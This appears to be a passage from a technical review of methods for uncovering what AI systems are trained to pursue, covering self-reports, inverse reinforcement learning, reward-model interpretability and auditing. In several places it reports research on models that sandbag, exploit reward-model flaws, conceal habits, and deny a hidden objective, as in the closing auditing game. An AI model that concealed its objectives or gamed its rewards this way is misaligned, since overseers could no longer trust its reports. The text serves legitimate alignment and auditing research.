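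Practice also improved reports about characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about a character, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like, could guide both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that even the reports of planted weights don't prove introspection, since fine-tuning may have had the side effect of teaching the models to report those weights.

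### When a self-report can be trusted

A model that follows its rule consistently may still describe it inaccurately, so an examiner can't infer one from the other. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models and followed one with 32 billion parameters through training. After 1,000 steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but not to report accurately, and in two of them the reports were negatively correlated with the choices by the end.

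The difference depended partly on where the model stored the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, the model that reported its preferences accurately relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one did. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers produced markedly better reports than training later layers as well. The researchers suggest that the preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them.

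They also used attribution to check whether the same fine-tuned weights drove both the choices and the reports. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so a low score for a single model doesn't show that its report is wrong.

Self-reports look much less useful for behaviour that nobody planted. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in different subjects. The average correlation between the predictions and the models' actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when a model was shown the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about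 themselves predicted the model's behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Asking about "you" also made the predictions more flattering, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour.

These results are compatible with Plunkett's, because a model can't infer a random weight for ceiling height from general knowledge about AI systems. But a rule learned in short, narrow fine-tuning may be much easier to report than a tendency that developed throughout training. Success with planted rules is therefore limited evidence that a model can describe the rules it picked up by itself.

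In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred versions of one language model, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these versions describe its habit. Someone can attach the adapter to a new version of the same model and ask about its behaviour. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to conceal a habit, an AI investigator with the adapter identified 59% of the habits, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method.

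The adapter also produces false reports. It described deliberate underperformance on tests in 33.0% of replies when attached to two models trained to behave that way, and in 15.8% when attached to comparable models that did not. On a model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, it named 16 of 52 habits but never the objective behind them, getting high scores from the reward model.

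## Inferring a reward from a trained policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't depend on a model's account of itself. The examiner works back from behaviour to a reward in four steps:

1. Collect behaviour, such as a robot's journeys or a language model's responses.
2. Assume how behaviour depends on reward. The agent might always take the best action, for example, or merely take better actions more often.
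3. Fit a reward that would explain the behaviour under that assumption.
4. Check the reward against something that played no part in the fit, such as behaviour in new situations or, in an experiment, the true reward.

Any behaviour is optimal under a zero reward, so every practical method adds a criterion besides optimality in the second or third step.

### Maximum-margin IRL

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the examiner can measure, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w lists their unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy π are the average discounted totals of each feature:

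μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's expected return is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same totals earn the same return whatever the weights are. The examiner estimates the expert's totals, μ_E, from recordings, picks an arbitrary policy as the first rival, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over its closest rival. This means maximising the smallest value of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) over all the rivals.
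2. Stop if that lead is close to zero.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the rivals.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has two features, the parcels it delivers and the kerbs it hits.

| Policy | Parcels | Kerbs hit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 1 |
| Arbitrary first rival | 1 | 2 |
| Best policy for weights (0.89, −0.45) | 4 | 2 |
| Best policy for weights (0, −1) | 2 | 0 |

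The expert differs from the first rival by (2, −1), so the first weights point in that direction. The best policy for those weights delivers more parcels than the expert but hits more kerbs, and the weights that now favour the expert most are (0, −1). After the third rival is added, the expert no longer scores higher than all three under any weights, so the search stops.

An equal mix of the last two policies averages 3 parcels and 1 kerb, as the expert does, so it earns the same reward as the expert under any weights. But only one of the two sets of weights that produced those policies gives parcels a nonzero weight. Abbeel and Ng prove only that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, which the algorithm may never recover. Their guarantee is enough for someone who wants a robot that drives like the expert, but it doesn't show what the expert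 was pursuing.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many ways of behaving can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random one, which assumes nothing beyond the totals. If a path ζ has feature totals f(ζ), its probability is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where θ holds the reward weights and Z is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7. To fit θ, the examiner makes the recorded paths as probable as possible by gradient ascent. The gradient is the average feature totals in the recordings minus the average totals that the current θ predicts.

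Suppose a driver takes the motorway on three of four trips between the same two towns, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. At θ = 0 the model predicts an even split, so the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and θ increases. It converges where e^θ/(e^θ + 1) = 0.75, which gives θ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The one trip by the back road makes it possible to estimate how strong the preference is. If the driver had always taken the motorway, θ would have grown without limit.

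Ziebart's group applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The formula is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome, and the original version for uncertain outcomes relied on a heuristic argument. This problem does not arise in text generation, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

### From a tuned language model back to its reward

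In RLHF, the penalty is for moving away from the original model, so the original's probabilities enter the formula. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to response y. Training maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Adding a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

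R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another removes Z:

R(y₁) − R(y₂) = β [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

Take a prompt with two possible responses and β = 0.1:

| Response | Original probability | Tuned probability | Log of the ratio |
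|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.470 |

The logs differ by 1.386, so the first response's reward is 0.139 higher. An examiner who saw only the tuned model would find the two responses equally likely and might conclude that they earned the same reward.

Z varies from prompt to prompt, so the calculation can't show whether a good answer to one question earned more than a good answer to another. The other assumptions can also fail:

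- **β is unknown.** Every difference is then wrong by the same factor. The order of the responses survives, and so do the ratios between differences.
- **Training stopped early.** If the probabilities had only reached 0.35 and 0.65, the calculation would give 0.077, little more than half the true difference. Training may also have progressed further on some responses than on others, in which case even the order can be wrong.
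- **The original model is missing.** Assuming that both responses started out equally likely gives a difference of zero. If the examiner substitutes a related model, the calculation attributes every difference between the substitute and the real original to the reward.

A good fit doesn't rule out any of these failures, because the formula produces a reward that exactly explains the change between any two models that give every response nonzero probability. This holds even if the second model was never trained with reinforcement learning.

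### An early attempt with a toxicity reward

Joselowitz and colleagues used a maximum-margin method instead of log ratios. They tuned Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They fitted a linear reward to pairs of non-toxic and toxic texts, with a heavier penalty for pairs it ranked in the wrong order.

The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 85%, but the results section reports 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. An appendix reports that the smaller model's recovered reward caught 50% of toxic test sentences and passed 99.2% of non-toxic ones, which would be an accuracy of 74.6% on the balanced test set. All these figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the training reward. Both recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the classifier that supplied the training reward,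 so neither can be an exact copy of it.

The only rank correlation comes from a toy task in which a model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is" with an adjective. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40. The true reward was about 0.5 for non-toxic adjectives and −0.5 for toxic ones, plus random noise, so there was little meaningful ranking to recover within each group.

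The data for the main experiment already contained much of the answer. The researchers describe drawing both kinds of text from a labelled collection of 2,000 sentences, as a stand-in for perfect demonstrations. An examiner who didn't know that the reward concerned toxicity couldn't have sorted the sentences this way. Fitting a linear layer to the sorted sentences mostly tests whether the model's activations distinguish toxic text. Training the same layer without any RLHF model would have shown how much the tuned behaviour contributed, but the researchers don't report this control.

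Accuracy fell to 50% for the 70-million-parameter model, which RLHF had barely changed and whose text was about equally toxic before and after tuning. This suggests that the method finds little when the sorting no longer produces contrasting groups.

As a check, the researchers tuned new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the share of toxic continuations was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the shares were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The match for the larger model means little, because the original reward barely reduced its toxicity.

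### Telling two models' responses apart

The log-ratio formula requires the probability of each response, which an examiner may not have. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, estimate the same quantity from samples alone. They take one response from the tuned model and four from the original, all to the same prompt, and train a network to pick out the tuned model's response. The network gives each response a score r(y), and the probability it assigns to response i being the tuned one is

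exp(r(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct response.

The example above shows why this recovers a reward. Suppose an examiner has one sample from each model, and the samples are the first and second responses. The chance that the tuned model produced the first and the original produced the second is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The odds are therefore 4 to 1, and their logarithm, ln 4 = 1.386, equals the reward difference of 0.139 divided by β. The network can minimise its loss only by matching such odds, so its score estimates R/β plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues include β in one equation and drop it from the next, which affects only the scale.

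The paper tests the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the headline figure is the best of the five. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. The paper doesn't specify whether the correlations compare responses to the same prompt. If they mix prompts, the unknown constants could lower them, even with a perfect estimate for each prompt. With 5,000 training pairs instead of 50,000, the best correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

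They then retrained the original model on the recovered reward and compared the result with the tuned model.

| Model | KL divergence from the tuned model | Average true reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the tuned model | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
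| Tuned model itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining reduced the divergence from an already small 0.046 for the original model to 0.024, closing about half of the gap. It did better on average true reward, achieving 94% of the original gain.

Neither result is strong evidence that the recovered reward is the true one. A reward fitted to the difference between two models should turn the first into the second, whatever caused the difference. If training had stopped early, for example, the recovered reward would reproduce the half-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation also reproduced the behaviour slightly better without fitting a separate reward. The correlation with a known reward is better evidence, but an examiner can calculate it only in experiments where the reward is already known.

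### Splitting the reward into readable parts

Beigi and colleagues trained a network whose last step is linear, so they used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the score as a sum of contributions from separate features. To find features that reward bad behaviour, they flagged any feature whose average contribution on known bad examples was more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would be flagged if it added an average of 0.25 on the bad examples, which is three standard deviations above normal.

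In a model that wrote needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o summarised the text that activated each one, and the features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration (8), restatement (6), needless caveats (5) and padding with lists (3). In a model that refused too many harmless requests, the method flagged 19 features, which activated on stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety.

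Penalising the flagged part of the reward and retraining reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This supports the labels, because changing those features had the effect expected from their descriptions.

The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so somebody must already have noticed it. Simpler tests can also work when an examiner knows what to look for. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the flagged features scored 0.88 at recognising responses that exploited the length bias, and a simple length-based rule scored 0.79.

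Other researchers make the reward readable from the start. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search until they fit an expert's recorded behaviour. They tested this on simulated robots, simple worlds with written instructions, and phone tasks. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward for language models that is built from named features of whole responses. A readable reward is easier to check, but being readable doesn't make it more likely to be the reward that produced the behaviour.

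### A range of rewards instead of one

A single fitted reward gives no indication of how many others would have fitted equally well. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply it to language models with a reward θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is the average of a model's activations over response y. The calculation has three parts:

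- The **prior** treats each weight in θ as a draw from the same normal distribution centred on zero.
- The **likelihood** of each pair is 1/(1 + exp(−αθ·(φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)))), where y⁺ comes from the tuned model, y⁻ comes from the original and α is a fixed scale.
- The **posterior**, meaning the updated probability of each θ, is proportional to the prior times the likelihoods of all the pairs.

The likelihood is the formula that Beigi and colleagues use, with one original response per comparison and a linear reward instead of a network.

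Suppose there are two equally probable candidate rewards, A and B, and α = 1. On some pairs, A scores the tuned model's response 2 points higher than the other, which gives a likelihood of 0.88, while B scores both responses equally, which gives 0.5. Five such pairs make A about 17 times as probable as B. Pairs on which A and B give the same score difference don't change those odds.

Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by giving each weight its own normal distribution. They add the data in five batches, using the posterior from one batch as the prior for the next. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier, but each pair contained one response from the original model and one from the tuned model to the same prompt, with no sorting by toxicity. The recovered reward picked out the tuned model's response 75.2% of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for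 one with 8 billion. A perfect score was probably impossible because many of the original models' responses were harmless too. With a helpfulness reward, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

Here, retraining exposed a bad reward that the accuracy scores did not. A model retrained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second batch onwards, the retrained models wrote coherent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. Yet a fit from a single round was 76.0% accurate, slightly more than the 75.2% for a fit from all five.

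Two other measures are less convincing. Bou and colleagues interpret the sharp narrowing of the posterior over the five batches as a reduction in ambiguity, but more data can narrow a posterior even when no reward of the assumed form is correct. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a response's reward and the response's distance from the training data. With a linear reward and independent weights, that uncertainty is a kind of squared distance, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

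The uncertainty could still help an auditor find inputs on which the recovered reward is unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty distinguished the affected outputs with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity score. *X-KD* (2026) later used Bayesian IRL to train one language model to learn from another.

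### Rewards from models that never had one

The same mathematics yields a reward even for a model that only learned to copy example answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, treat the model's logits as values Q(s,a), where s is the text so far and a is the next token. With V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the possible tokens, the model's log probability for a token is Q(s,a) − V(s). If s′ is the text after adding the token, the undiscounted Bellman equation is Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′). Substituting it gives

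log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log probability of each token is therefore a reward plus a potential-based shaping term, so maximizing it leads to the same best policy as maximizing the reward alone.

Log probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −6.9, and twenty total −13.9. Li and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the log probabilities assigned by a copy of the model saved halfway through training. In one test, they altered a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere.

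They then trained four models further on these rewards. GPT-4o chose the new models' answers over the original models' answers in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of instructions. Without the halfway copy, the range was 40% to 51%.

These rewards are useful for training, but nobody had scored the models, so there is no true reward to compare them with. Because the comparison uses a copy from halfway through training, the difference in log probabilities measures which tokens became more likely in the second half, and a copy from another point would give a different reward. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained could therefore recover a plausible reward where none existed.

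### Rewards with memory

Some behaviour doesn't fit any reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, a warehouse robot in a corridor should go one way if it is carrying a parcel and the other way if it isn't. An examiner who records only its location will see it make different choices in the same place. Shehab and colleagues study reward machines, which handle this by keeping track of the stage of the task.

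The method expresses the search for stages and events as a logic problem. When two journeys lead to different behaviour in the same place, they rule out some solutions, and a standard solver lists the rest.

They tested it on a 4 × 4 grid, where a robot had to visit four areas in order. With four possible stages, their general guarantee requires journeys of up to 256 steps, but 9 steps were enough. The solver found 36 solutions, all the same machine with the stages and events renamed. In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, it found 12 solutions, which again differed only in their names.

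Even these short journeys produced 414 million informative pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. To use fewer pairs, Shehab and colleagues started with 6-step journeys and looked for new pairs on which the remaining solutions were split about evenly, because each such pair can eliminate about half of them. This approach used 292,000 pairs and took half the time, although it needed journeys of up to 13 steps. In the best setting, 96.6% of trials had reached the correct set of solutions by that length.

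The solver finds the stages and events, and a separate IRL step has to find the size of each reward. The method also assumes that the examiner knows the robot's exact action probabilities after each history. An examiner with only recorded journeys would have to estimate those probabilities and decide whether an apparent difference between two histories was real or due to chance.

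## Reading a reward from inside reward models and agents

An examiner who has the network that computes a reward doesn't need inverse reinforcement learning, because they can run the network on any input and see the score. They still need to work out what the scores depend on.

### Early work on learned rewards

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in simple games, then tried to work out what the networks had learned. In one game, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which starts in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward network receives a picture from before each move and one from after. The researchers made saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted reward.

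The true rule needs both pictures, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. The network responded almost entirely to the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. They tested this guess on moves they constructed by hand.

| Situation after the move | True reward | Network's output |
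|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one just reached | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Strongly negative |

In a version of the game with two goals, the shortcut gave wrong outputs of about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But an agent trained on these outputs did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The shortcut would fail badly if the game contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, because the agent would earn reward for going to that object.

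In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network responded mainly to the score display. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already warned that saliency-map explanations of game-playing agents are often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommended testing them with altered inputs, as the hand-made moves do.

### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Saliency maps also pick up differences that don't affect behaviour, such as those from potential-based shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove these first. They search for the potential Φ that makes the shaped reward, r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), as simple as possible, then plot that instead of r. Their measures of simplicity include the average absolute reward over all moves and how much the reward changes from one step to the next.

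An invented 2-by-2 grid has the goal G in one corner, B and C next to it, and A opposite. The designer's reward is 1 for entering G, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other move. Here γ = 0.9, and the learned reward also includes shaping based on distance to G. The last two columns show the result of adding two different potentials, both 0 at G.

| Move | Learned reward | Φ = 2 at A, 1 at B and C | Φ = 2.9 at A, 2 at B and C |
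|---|---|---|---|
| A to B or C | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B or C to A | −0.8 | 0 | −0.19 |
| B or C to G | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average size | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

With the first potential, the reward for moving from A to B becomes 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = 0, which recovers the designer's reward. But the second potential gives a smaller average and a different rule, "lose 0.19 for stepping away from the goal". The agent goes straight to G under either reward. The simplest equivalent reward is therefore not always the one the designer wrote. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several measures of simplicity and showing the user every result.

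On a 10-by-10 grid, their search turned three heavily shaped rewards back into something close to the original. It did worse on rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons, which still looked noisy afterwards. Since no potential could remove this noise, they concluded that the noise probably reflected real errors in the learned reward.

### Splitting a language model's reward into parts

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a different last step. It multiplies its final activations h by a fixed list of weights w and adds a bias b, giving a single number, r = w·h + b, instead of a score for every possible next token. Each layer adds its output to h, so the reward can be divided into contributions from the layers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that calculates these contributions. The software also tests each component by patching, which means replacing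 the component's activations with those from a worse response and measuring how much the reward changes.

The two methods gave conflicting results. For one pair of responses, the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching the late layers changed almost nothing. Patching the first layer had the largest effect, 30.31. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for another, although each average covers only three pairs of responses.

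Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that other paths compensate when a late layer is missing. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last layer, because only a normalisation step comes after it. The last layer may add about the same amount to both responses. The effect of the first layer is unsurprising, since replacing its activations is close to replacing the text.

Even when layer 31's contribution is measured correctly, it doesn't explain the score in terms a person can understand. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features. Beigi and colleagues used the same form for their inferred reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues kept the first half of a Llama model's layers, attached an autoencoder trained on general text, and used preference data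 to train those layers and one weight per feature. GPT-4o described each feature from the texts that activated it.

| Description | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

These descriptions may oversimplify the features. One of the three example texts for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so the feature may partly reward polite endings. The evidence for a safety feature is better, because rescaling its weight raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left other scores almost unchanged.

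The readable model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a larger conventional model. *SparseRM* (2025) similarly trains a single scoring layer on sparse-autoencoder features. Both designs require training a new reward model, so they don't directly help an examiner who receives a finished one.

### Measuring what a finished reward model favours

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models each scored about 256,000 tokens. One of them gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, possibly because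 those words appeared mostly in rejected examples.

A follow-up traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models from which the reward models were trained. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The difference persisted when both kinds were trained on identical preference data, and it also appeared in the original language models' probabilities. Part of what a reward model favours can therefore come from the network it started as, and studying only the preference labels would miss that part.

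The follow-up also showed that inferring a reward from the log ratio of two models' probabilities can score nonsense tokens above plausible answers. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a plausible answer that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log ratio of only 0.69. Multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities changes these scores to about 0.0000035 and 0.21. With this correction, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

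Single words can't reveal preferences about the form of a whole response. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for such preferences. A language model examines scored responses and suggests attributes that might raise the score. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute. The search then keeps the attributes that the reward model scores higher but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates as worse, and tries variations of them.

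For one leading reward model, 10 of the 17 final candidate preferences passed statistical tests on new prompts. One was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. Adding false details about a made-up event raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the altered version only 15.6% of the time. Some preferences depended on the topic. Lists raised the scores of answers to how-to questions by 2.30 but raised scores by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts, so "prefers lists" would be a poor description of the rule.

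Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used the weights to test whether a bias depends on a single direction in the activations. To find a direction for hedging, they subtracted the average activations for direct answers from the average for hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed that direction p from the activations h:

h − (p·h)p

Removing the direction p = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Before this correction, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. The correction reduced this bias, and also worked for biases related to the length and position of an answer. It didn't work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or for preferences about the writing style of particular language models.

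Several recent reward models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An older model showed the familiar bias towards long answers.

### Putting a preference rule into words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) develops a method that an examiner can use with only a record of judgements. Constitutional AI trains a language model using feedback based on a written list of principles. The inverse problem is to recover such a list from pairs of responses and the choice that people or a model made in each pair.

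1. Show a language model one pair at a time, with the choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group principles with similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. For every principle and every pair, ask the model which response the principle favours, or whether it is irrelevant.
5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keep the top few.

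With 65 pairs, for example, a principle with 40 correct and 15 incorrect votes scores 25. The method discards a principle with 5 correct votes and no incorrect ones because it is relevant to less than 8% of the pairs.

Findeis and colleagues test the list by having a language model use it to judge new pairs. On one set of human preferences, even without the principles, GPT-4o already agreed with people, so there was little room for improvement. They therefore reversed all the labels and repeated the test.

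| Pairs used to find the principles | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% |

The recovered principles helped a great deal, but "choose the worse response" would have described the hidden rule more briefly and more accurately. If GPT-4o agrees with 27% of the reversed labels, reversing its choices would give 73% agreement. The result also depends on which model is the judge, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the principles that GPT-4o had written.

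*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) adds a refinement step. A language model receives the pairs that a principle gets wrong and some that it gets right, then adds conditions or exceptions to the principle. Enough exceptions could fit any set of choices, so a refined principle needs to be tested on new pairs.

Predicting a reward model's choices is also a weaker test of an explanation than changing them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reward model scored one response above another, then tests the explanation by editing both responses. Adding the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35.57% of the time. Those of an explainer trained on the results of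 such tests passed 48.44% of the time, but they predicted the reward model's preferred response in 91.56% of cases. An explanation can apparently predict a choice without naming what caused it, although clumsy edits may explain some of the failures.

### Feedback and goals inside an agent

Sometimes the examiner has the trained agent but not the reward model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) estimate the feedback signal from a tuned language model's activations. They convert the activations into a sparse set of features and train a probe, a small predictor, on those features. They compare the probe's estimates with the true feedback, and check whether the probe relies on features that GPT-4 rates as relevant.

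An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that tuning put it there or that it affects the model's behaviour. An examiner would have to run the same probe on the original model to see how much tuning added, as with the toxicity reward that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered. A language model might also represent which outputs reward models score highly without using that information to raise its own scores, unlike a model trained to score highly.

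Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Some of the network's channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the maze, track where the cheese is. The researchers took those channels' activations from a run with the cheese somewhere else and copied them into the current run. This could move the agent's target without moving the cheese.

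When the copied activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the method usually failed, and the agent went to the top right, where the cheese had previously been. The cheese channels therefore influence where the agent goes, but they compete with a tendency to go to a familiar place, similar to the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right.

An edit that changes an agent's moves doesn't necessarily change its goal, since it might only make "go left" more likely. An examiner could test this by editing the channels to represent the cheese as being on the left, in a maze where a wall forces the agent to go right first. The agent should take the detour if it has a new target, but run into the wall if it only has a bias to the left.

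| Test | Unused information | Bias towards one move | Target that guides behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can detect it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it changes the agent's moves | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent takes a detour to the new place | No | No | Yes |

Even the detour would show only that a represented location guides the agent, not that a represented reward does. To test whether a represented reward guides it, an examiner could put two objects at equal distances from the agent and change the reward the network appears to predict for one of them, without changing either represented location. If the agent switches to the object with the higher predicted reward, and edits of the same size to unrelated channels don't cause the same switch, then the prediction affects its choice. The comparison is needed because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the network could change the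 agent's route.

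## Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

The researchers who studied the maze agent already suspected that its target was the cheese, but an auditor of a language model may have no initial guess, and questioning the model may produce a denial that it has an objective. To practise auditing under these conditions, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up a blind game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. A red team planted an objective in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four blue teams tried to work out what it was.

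### How the red team planted the objective

The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake. The red team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them, even for an omelette. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the company's summary of the project, describes three parts to the training:

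1. Train the model on AI-written documents that report all 52 errors as facts.
2. Train it to exploit 47 of the errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes.
3. Train it never to admit why it does so.

Without the third part, the model readily gave its reason when asked. Training can teach a model to hide an objective, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

### One objective or many habits

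A model that exploits 47 errors might have learned 47 separate habits rather than a general objective. To check this, the red team had kept the other five errors out of the second part of the training. The model exploited those five as well, along with new errors that it learned about only during the test. Separate habits would not explain either result. Like the moved coin in CoinRun, the five errors distinguish between two rules that gave identical behaviour throughout training.

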